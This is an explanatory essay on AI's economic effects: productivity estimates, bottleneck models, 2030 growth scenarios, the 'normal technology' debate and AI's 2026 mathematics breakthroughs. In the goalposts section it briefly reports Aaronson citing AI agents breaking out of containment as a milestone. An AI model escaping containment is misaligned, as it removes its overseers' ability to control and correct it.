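*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post on Acemoglu's draft, called a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible for each year, but not as a ten-year total. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached about 0.7 points a year by questioning Acemoglu's choice of data. They kept his method, so the tenfold difference from his ten-year estimate came from the inputs.

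It doesn't take extreme inputs to produce a large difference. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, work through the same kind of sum for one of their scenarios. At the start of 2030, AI affects 30 per cent of the work people do, firms use it for 40 per cent of that, and it cuts the cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale (about 36 per cent). With labour at 60 per cent of costs, the result is

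0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032.

Each of the four inputs is less than twice Acemoglu's, but the gain is 4.6 times as large and comes in just over half the time.

Acemoglu's 23 per cent is probably his weakest input. It came from a study of whether it would be worthwhile for firms to build computer vision systems for particular jobs. A language model costs much less to apply to a new task, because the firm doesn't have to build a separate system for each one. His 27 per cent saving is easier to defend, since the trials of AI scribes and of experienced programmers found smaller savings, and in one case a loss.

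At the high end of the estimates, an earlier Anthropic study estimated that the models of 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, or 1.1 points to total factor productivity growth, if everyone was using them within a decade. TIME noted that this would double the growth rate since 2019. The researchers used Claude to estimate from its own conversations how long each task would have taken without AI. They couldn't observe how long people spent checking and correcting the answers, which took up much of the time in the experiments.

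Another criticism concerns what Acemoglu counted. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the four ways he says AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks from people, helping people with tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His headline figure covers only the first two. He gave reasons for expecting little from the others within ten years, but the largest use of graphics chips turned out to be one that game developers had not planned, which is a reason to doubt any estimate that leaves out new uses.

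### Bottlenecks

Hulten's rule becomes less accurate when savings are large, because the result then depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose it can't, so every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each task, and workers can move freely between tasks. An economy uses 100 hours to make 100 units. A machine then makes 20 of those hours' work instant and free. The same 100 units now take only 80 hours, so 100 hours produce 125 units. In general, making a share s of the work instant multiplies output by 1/(1 − s).

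| Share of work made instant | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

A narrow capability adds little to output, however far it exceeds human ability. If a machine does a fifth of the work ten times as fast as people, output rises by 22 per cent. If it becomes infinitely fast, the gain is only 25 per cent. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program can speed up when only part of it can run on many processors at once.

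By contrast, output rises more than proportionally with the breadth of automation. Extending automation from 10 to 20 per cent of the work raises output from 1.11 to 1.25 times its original level, while extending it from 80 to 90 per cent raises output from 5 to 10 times that level. The early gains from a technology that keeps spreading to new tasks are therefore a poor guide to the later ones. A straight-line projection from the first 20 per cent would show output only roughly doubling at 90 per cent automation.

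Real tasks can partly replace one another, and the higher the elasticity of substitution, the more easily they do. Demirer and colleagues put it at 0.25 for the stages of software work. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both of Stanford, use 0.3 for tasks across the economy. They ask how much output would rise if machines could do certain tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changed. With an elasticity of σ, the answer is

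(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the tasks' share of costs. At σ = 0.5, this is the same as the simple formula. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited free software would add only about 2 per cent at that elasticity, and less than 1 per cent at 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti then suppose that machines take over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. At an elasticity of 0.3, the economy grows by only about 18 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the people who did the cognitive work take none of the remaining jobs. If they moved into those jobs and were as productive as everyone else there, output would rise by another 50 per cent, to nearly 1.8 times its original level. An accountant can't become an electrician immediately, so the gain in the first few years would probably lie between these two estimates.

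Computers show how bottlenecks limit productivity gains. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links can make AI more dangerous even as they delay its benefits. A program that is superhuman only at hacking would add little to output, but it could do great damage by breaking one essential part of the financial system.

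Past American economic growth also seems to have come mainly from shifting more tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but the machines already in use had kept improving, 87 per cent of the later growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared.

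The evidence for that figure is rough. Nobody has records of which tasks businesses automated in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti relied on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57 per cent, but breadth is still the larger factor.

### Could automated research raise growth itself?

The calculations so far concern one-time gains. A technology that permanently raised the growth rate would eventually matter far more, but no earlier technology has clearly done so. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which draws on a journal essay by Jones. The economy may have needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at that rate.

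AI could be an exception because it might do research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues find that generative AI has the features of both a general-purpose technology and an invention that improves the process of inventing, though they expect firms to take a long time to absorb it. If machines do the research, new ideas lead to better machines and higher output, which pays for more machines to find more ideas. When people do the research, a shortage of researchers soon limits this loop, because higher output doesn't produce more people.

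Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that growth could, in theory, accelerate without limit if machines did all the work of producing goods and ideas. They also showed how bottlenecks could prevent this. If one essential task still needs people, the economy can eventually grow only as fast as people improve at that task. Jones and Tonetti give an example in which machines do 95 per cent of all tasks in unlimited quantity. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its starting level, and growth then slows.

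Good ideas also become harder to find. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Korinek and colleagues use results from that study to assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields only about 0.35 per cent more ideas. In their most extreme scenario, research effort in 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI. That would raise the stock of ideas by 10 per cent in the long run, but by only 0.6 per cent in 2030. They call their estimate a lower bound because the model leaves out some ways AI could speed up its own development.

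Jones and Tonetti's simulations extend further into the future, and their results depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income only shows where the equations stop being usable. The faster simulation also begins with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate.

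Critics think even Jones's fast scenario is too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because AI will automate the remaining tasks sooner than Jones assumes. The main question is how soon AI can automate physical work. The weak links may disappear within a few years if AI can quickly design robots that build, repair and run experiments. But if robots improve as slowly as they have in the past, laboratories and construction sites will limit growth even if AI writes every research paper.

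### What the American figures showed in 2026

American productivity growth rose from an average of 1.3 per cent a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4 per cent since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (reported in Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

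The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup mostly predates the spread of generative AI and that AI's own effect on total productivity is still small. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS also doubts that the pattern across industries looks like the effect of a new technology. A separate Federal Reserve note (July 2026) found limited signs of a broad transformation in output and employment, although financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI.

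AI has had a clearer effect through spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the American economy would look like without the boom. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

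Imports explain most of the difference. When an American company buys a chip made in Taiwan, the purchase counts as investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import because the chip was made abroad. Furman assumed that 75 per cent of the additional spending went abroad, or about 1 per cent of GDP. The economy was also close to full employment, so in the model the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, which discourages house-building and other investment.

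The stock market has added about as much to GDP as the construction has. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since the release of ChatGPT, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including this effect doubles Furman's estimate of the GDP gain to 0.6 per cent. If the construction boom and the stock market gains both disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to produce small responses and may understate the effects.

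Both estimates measure how much people and companies are buying. They would be the same if the data centres turned out to be useless, so they are not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive. Furman believes a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

### Scenarios for 2030 and Coyle's objection

Korinek and colleagues built three scenarios from different assumptions about how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it saves. Without AI, their model economy would grow by 2 per cent a year.

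| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with an economy without AI | GDP growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 15.4% |

In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity rises by only about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more because automated tasks need machines. Higher returns on capital encourage investors to supply them, and the extra machines raise output beyond the efficiency gain. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 per cent higher because people are still needed for physical tasks. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

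Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the three scenarios. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027, so the unremarkable productivity figures of 2026 are compatible with any of them. The researchers also assume no rapid progress in robotics, which is one reason their model stops at 2030.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), published in December, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle criticises nearly all such studies for looking at how much AI could help people produce and neglecting what they would want to buy. In her view, growth comes from meeting needs that people value, and a technology stops driving growth once it has met a need cheaply. People had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, but less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity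 generation is now only about 2 per cent of British GDP and printing 0.5 per cent, although the rest of the economy depends on both.

Voice shopping supports her point about demand, because few owners of Amazon's voice assistants wanted to shop that way. Her figures for electricity and printing are less of a challenge to the economists than they seem, because spending also shifts towards whatever remains scarce in the bottleneck models, so a technology's share of GDP can shrink as it becomes cheaper. That share is also a poor measure of what people would lose without the technology, since Britain without electricity would be poorer by far more than 2 per cent.

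The models do leave out new products that people might want once AI has made the old ones cheap, and Coyle doesn't offer a way to estimate their value. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge a different gap on the demand side. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which can put other people out of work, and the model leaves this out. This effect would matter most in the extreme scenario, where unemployment is highest.

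## What past episodes imply about new AI systems

Economists' scenarios for American growth in 2030 run from 2.4 per cent to more than 15 per cent, and some people use past episodes to choose between them. They argue that earlier computing breakthroughs also astonished observers but had modest economic effects, and that the new systems are similar enough that their effects will probably be modest too. Ferguson (2026) makes a brief version of this argument in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don’t Get It*. He thinks anyone who knows past hype cycles can see that today's young technologists expect too much from AI, though he also accuses mainstream economists of tunnel vision.

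The conclusion depends on what "modest" means. A modest effect could be one too small to notice in national productivity figures, or one that is noticeable but leaves long-run growth unchanged. By the second definition, even electricity had a modest effect, because American income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

People remember chess programs, expert systems and Watson together partly because all three disappointed somebody. A list of cases chosen for being disappointing can't show how often breakthroughs disappoint. Suppose computing had produced 20 celebrated breakthroughs, and four of them had changed the whole economy. A writer who picked six disappointments from the other 16 would report no successes, although the true success rate was 20 per cent.

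Even a random sample of six cases would be weak evidence. If the true success rate were 20 per cent, six failures in a row would happen about 26 per cent of the time (0.8^6). At the usual 5 per cent significance level, six failures would rule out only success rates above 39 per cent. The episodes also aren't independent. IBM took part in four of them, and speech recognition and machine translation advanced through the same statistical method.

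The usual list leaves out the internet, spreadsheets and web search, which nearly every industry now uses. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. When a user changed one figure in a budget, the program updated every total that depended on it, and many businesses bought their first small computer to run it. All three technologies belong to the wave of computing behind the productivity revival of the late 1990s, so computing as a whole passed the lower threshold for a transformative effect, at least for a while, but not the higher one.

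A defender of the argument could reasonably exclude spreadsheets because nobody thought they were intelligent, but this makes the argument much weaker. If people were amazed by chess programs and barely noticed spreadsheets, their amazement is a poor guide to economic effects in either direction. A forecaster should then ignore that amazement and ask how often computing technologies of any kind have become important.

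Whether a breakthrough seems to have disappointed also depends on when it is judged. Machine translation looked like a failure in 1966, and driverless taxis looked like one in 2022. Some breakthroughs also had effects outside their own fields. Graphics processors and the language models of speech research both contributed to today's AI, so nobody can yet say how large their effects are. Anyone who counts those effects as modest is assuming that today's AI will have modest effects, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

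In the older episodes, the products that companies built on these breakthroughs usually earned less money, and earned it later, than their sellers had forecast. That is a good reason to discount sales forecasts from AI companies, but it is weak evidence of what the technology will do over thirty years.

### Are the new systems like the old ones?

The clearest difference between new AI systems and earlier breakthroughs is breadth. Deep Blue's chess chips could only play chess, while a current language model can write software, draft a doctor's note, translate a contract and prove a theorem. Under the bottleneck formula, breadth matters more to output than superhuman skill at a few tasks.

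But people claimed breadth for older systems too. Claude Shannon expected chess methods to lead to machines that translated languages and designed circuits. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon called one of their programs the General Problem Solver, though it handled only logic and puzzles that someone had already put into a suitable form. IBM built a system for a quiz show and then applied the technology to cancer treatment. In each case, people predicted that skill at one task would carry over to others. Testers can now score the same model on work from dozens of fields, so claims of breadth rest partly on observation.

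Observers of new AI systems can easily overstate what they have seen. Epoch AI's staff found in November 2026 that no model met their standard on any of the tasks they set. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. The three researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

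Some critics expect the gap to close. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) describes a way to automate almost any task by paying enough people to record themselves doing it and adding the recordings to the next round of training. This should work for tasks that people already do well and can demonstrate, but it is less promising when the recordings don't show which decisions were right. For example, IBM could have recorded thousands of cancer specialists without learning which treatments were best.

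Generative AI has also reached users faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that having access to a capability isn't the same as using it. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. But use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI made the choice automatic in GPT-5, which weakens their point. People had neglected the models largely because they had to select them from a menu. A product change removed that obstacle almost at once, whereas changing a hospital's staffing takes much longer.

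AI also helps build its successors, and one estimate suggests it is already speeding up progress at Anthropic considerably. Computers have done something similar for decades, since engineers need design software to lay out new chips, but American economic growth did not accelerate as a result. AI would differ from earlier computing if it could do nearly all of the research itself, including the open-ended parts, where Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers judged its work inadequate.

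AI is attracting far more money than earlier computing breakthroughs did. Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, cites an estimate by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centres and related equipment will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6 per cent of American GDP a year. Japan's Fifth Generation project cost about $400 million. If current AI disappoints, lack of funds won't be the reason. But spending isn't evidence that customers want the product, as Meta's losses on virtual reality show.

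Today's AI systems differ from chess programs and Watson mainly in what a single system can do. Much as with those earlier systems, somebody still has to build a useful product, check its work and reorganise a workplace around it.

### "Normal technology" and its critics

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that these later steps will determine how quickly AI changes the economy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Readers sometimes misread the title as a claim that AI will turn out to be trivial.

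Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four steps, as *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, explains. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way of training models. Companies turn it into products. People and firms decide to use the products. Finally, organisations change their procedures, and governments change laws, to suit the new way of working. Each step has its own speed limit, and a better model removes only some of these limits. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it.

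This argument is stronger than the one from disappointing episodes because it gives a mechanism and doesn't rely on a selected list. It also doesn't require AI research to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" should not cast doubt on their view. They gave decades as the median outcome, without probabilities.

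Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics mostly about whether AI could remove the later obstacles itself. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the main question is whether AI will learn to improve its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't overcome limits outside the machine. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

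They are probably right about licensing laws, clinical trials and construction times. Their reply is weaker about existing firms' reluctance to reorganise, since an AI system that could do whole jobs would let a new company start without the old procedures. Factory owners got the full benefit of electric motors only in new buildings, so the change took decades. A software or accounting company doesn't need a building designed around its machines, so new firms could replace old ones more quickly.

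theahura argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can come to do everything people do, and that if it can, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will remain. This goes too far, because Simon's point about comparative advantage still applies while computing power is scarce. Timing also matters, since two people could agree that machines will eventually do all work but disagree by fifty years about when.

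The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to readers wanting it to be true. The historian Adam Tooze makes a similar complaint about historical comparisons in general. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he writes that uncertain people turn to history and come away with a story that reassures them. People who warn of a new fascism or invoke the nuclear arms race know that the old fascism lost and that the world survived the arms race. As a result, he thinks, they underestimate how new their situation is.

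Tooze was attacking the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, and he doesn't mention Narayanan and Kapoor. But his description fits the argument from past episodes very well, because that argument implies that readers have little to prepare for. It fits the "normal technology" thesis less well, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect upheaval that nobody can predict in detail, and by November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani were calling for dramatic institutional change.

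A comforting conclusion can still be true, and Tooze offers no general way to tell a new situation from a familiar one. He does give one financial difference, that the American government could have wound down the Manhattan Project without causing a stock market crash, whereas too much wealth now depends on AI for the same to be true of it. This is a good reason to expect AI to matter to the economy even if the technology disappoints, but it isn't evidence that the technology will succeed. In *what times are these*, Tooze takes no position on the size of AI's effect, writing that "no one knows."

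The evidence on adoption so far mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians by a scholar of technology, describes a "totally normal" pattern in which a few enthusiasts try new tools, other people watch them, and most wait until the benefit is obvious. The talk draws on decades of sociology but has no new data on AI, so it is better evidence about how people usually behave than about whether AI is an exception.

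### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because AI's abilities there improved so much in one year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Researchers and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

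In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, at least when an outside force acts on the fluid. People contributed crucial ideas. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $15 million or more on computing. On 6 October the company released results on 372 other problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

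Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same conjecture about the limits of computation. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the conjecture concerns two similar formulas for turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. One is easy to compute, and both companies proved that the other needs far more additions and multiplications as the grid grows. Because two rival companies solved the same old problem within hours of each other, their success is hard to attribute to luck or to one specially built machine.

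Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the October results in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. About 42 per cent came with a complete proof that the checking program Lean had verified. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

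The list of 372 includes only the problems on which the model produced a result, about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had given it. Specialists had failed for years to solve many of them. At $1,000 an attempt, including failures, the whole exercise would have cost about $4 million, or less than $11,000 per result.

The mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. Few mathematicians would say so now. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had considered one of the October results "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart.

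None of this had much immediate economic value. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. One result is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly to split a signal into its frequencies, but Aaronson didn't expect anyone to use the new method because the improvement is minute. He thought the lack of immediate uses was beside the point, because mathematical ideas help other sciences and technologies after people have understood them. He had no doubt that some of the papers' ideas would eventually have practical value.

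Understanding is likely to take a long time. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on one of the problems, and she found its proof so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help. Bessis (2026) had warned in April, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, that AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it". He quoted the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems alone. Bessis also recalled announcing a theorem of his own without writing out the proof. Because he had claimed the result, nobody else had a reason to write it up. AI could do the same to hundreds of theorems at once, leaving correct proofs that nobody has an incentive to explain.

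AI mathematics did have one practical consequence before the end of the year. An AI system at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that undermines some of the main encryption methods that organisations were adopting to protect against future quantum computers. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, saw no imminent danger, because an attacker would need a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and the algorithm is still too slow to be practical. But he expects designers to fall back on methods with longer keys.

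Banks, governments and almost every website depend on encryption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reported that the US National Security Agency had advised organisations to move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately, after OpenAI and Anthropic made further discoveries that they have not published. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, was unimpressed by the alarm. People still use RSA encryption 32 years after Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break it. Recht is right that a theoretical attack can remain harmless for decades, but organisations have to choose their encryption long before an attack works. The economic effect so far is a cost, because organisations will have to pay to replace their encryption just to stay as safe as they were.

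### How mathematics compares with chess

Chess and mathematics were both prestigious tests of intelligence, and machines came to outperform people at both while ordinary life changed little. The table shows where the comparison with new AI systems holds.

| Point of comparison | Chess after 1997 | Mathematics in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and scoring | Complete rules and a clear result | Software can check a proof, but people mostly choose the questions |
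| The machine | Built to play chess | General models that also write text and software |
| What a success leaves behind | A finished game | A theorem that others can build on |
| What people can still do | Compete with each other | Explain and apply results, but not be first to prove them |
| Direct economic use | Very little | None known for the October results, but later work affects encryption |

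The main similarity between past episodes and AI's recent success is that both involve rules and scoring, which limits what anyone can infer from that success. A model can try thousands of proofs and discard those that fail a check, but it can't test business plans this way. The results in mathematics are strong evidence about other work that a computer can check, such as parts of programming and chip design, and weaker evidence about management or medicine.

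Theorems differ from Go victories mainly in their lasting value. As djbinder points out, professional Go players can keep competing however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved. Engineers, scientists and other AI systems can use it indefinitely. Mathematics employs few people, so even free and unlimited proofs would hardly change national output directly. Any larger effects would have to come through other fields, as they did with graphics chips.

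Choosing mathematical questions may remain a human task for longer than answering them. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because that question turns mathematicians into spectators. Aaronson, who published the essay, described its theme as people imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting. If people keep making that choice, the profession could survive, though perhaps with fewer jobs.

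### Who has moved the goalposts?

Aaronson complains that people keep changing what would convince them, which he calls a "neverending shell game". They say that of course AI can now solve famous problems, nobody ever denied it, and they will reconsider when it does the next thing. He says that if he had seen the news of September 2026 twenty years earlier, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of an "AI Singularity", a runaway rise in machine intelligence. He adds that even his most sceptical colleagues in 2006 would have accepted that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems.

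It is fair to criticise anyone who named a famous mathematical problem as the decisive test and then chose another. That criticism doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who said in advance that breakthroughs in capability wouldn't settle the question of economic effects. The sceptics of 2006 may also have been wrong about what their milestone implied, just as Simon and others in the 1950s misjudged what a chess victory would show.

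Still, if no breakthrough can weaken a thesis, some other evidence must be able to. The "normal technology" view is consistent with slow adoption over decades, and also with a sudden rise near the end of that period. Forecasters can avoid shifting their criteria later by writing down early what they expect to see and when.

### How far one difference should move an estimate

A difference between old and new systems should change a forecast without replacing it. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a celebrated technology will be transformative, which is a probability of 10 per cent. The new technology has a feature, such as proven breadth, that is four times as common among transformative technologies as among the rest. The forecaster multiplies the odds by four:

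(1 × 4) to 9 = 4 to 9, and 4/(4 + 9) ≈ 31 per cent.

In the same calculation with 100 technologies, ten are transformative, and eight of those have the feature. Of the other 90, 18 have it. So 26 technologies have the feature, and eight of them, or about 31 per cent as before, are transformative. The feature roughly triples the probability that a technology is transformative, but a technology with the feature is still more likely than not to fall short.

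These numbers are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. The same feature would raise the probability from 25 to 57 per cent if the starting odds were 1 to 3, but only from 1 to about 4 per cent if they were 1 to 99. Nobody has measured the factor of four. Doing so would require a list of technologies compiled before their effects were known.

The calculation also shows why earlier claims of breadth matter. Suppose sellers claimed breadth for nine of the ten transformative technologies and for 63 of the other 90. A claim of breadth would then raise the probability that a technology is transformative only from 10 to 12.5 per cent (9/72). Breadth that testers have observed deserves more weight, because few of the failures had it.

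Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. A tool that does many things attracts many users for that reason, so fast adoption is weaker evidence once breadth has been counted. Even if fast adoption, like breadth, were four times as common among transformative technologies as among others, it would raise the odds by much less than another factor of four. Multiplying by four again would overstate the odds at 16 to 9, or 64 per cent.

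Disappointing news should also change the estimate, in proportion to its strength as evidence. Productivity statistics don't yet show a clear gain from AI. Suppose the same would be true, at this stage, of 80 per cent of transformative technologies and 100 per cent of others. The odds of 4 to 9 would become 3.2 to 9, and the probability that AI is transformative would fall from 31 to 26 per cent. The change is small because electricity and computers also took a long time to raise productivity.

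### Four forecasts

A single probability that AI will be "transformative" combines several questions that can be answered with different kinds of evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference, Narayanan suggests a measure for each stage: benchmarks for new methods, trials of how much products help their users, surveys of early use, and economic indicators for the final stage. The probabilities below are rough judgements, with dates so that readers can check them against what happens.

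AI systems will almost certainly keep improving at tasks that software can check. There is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that people and AI systems will have resolved more than half of djbinder's 100 problems by the end of 2027. If they resolve fewer than five in the first half of 2027, the recent pace was probably a one-time result of solving the easier problems. It would be much more significant if expert reviewers accepted papers by AI agents on the same terms as papers by people, because that would show that the progress extends to open-ended research.

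Reliability is harder to predict. There is about an even chance that by the end of 2027 some model will meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff on at least half of the tasks it sets. Leech and colleagues noted that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within four days of the October release. Such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics, but most office work has no equivalent of Lean to find the mistakes. The estimate should rise if trials show that users do no worse when they stop checking the output, and fall if two more generations of models still need as much checking.

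AI will probably spread widely over the next several years without changing most workplaces much. Most American office workers are likely to use it every week by the end of 2028, while most employers keep roughly the same jobs and approval procedures. Rules will also change slowly. There is about an 85 per cent chance that Medicare will still require a physician's final interpretation before it pays for reading a scan at the end of 2028. Change would look faster if insurers agreed to cover decisions that software makes alone, or if new firms with a fraction of the staff took customers from established ones, but a rise in the number of registered users would be weak evidence.

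The effect on output is the most uncertain. There is roughly a 40 per cent chance that American labour productivity will grow faster from 2027 to 2030 than its post-war boom rate of 2.8 per cent a year, and perhaps a 5 per cent chance that GDP will grow by more than 10 per cent in any of those years. Faster productivity growth in the industries that use AI most would raise the first estimate, but more spending on data centres would not. The second depends mainly on physical work, so it would rise if cheap robots could build, repair and run experiments without close supervision.
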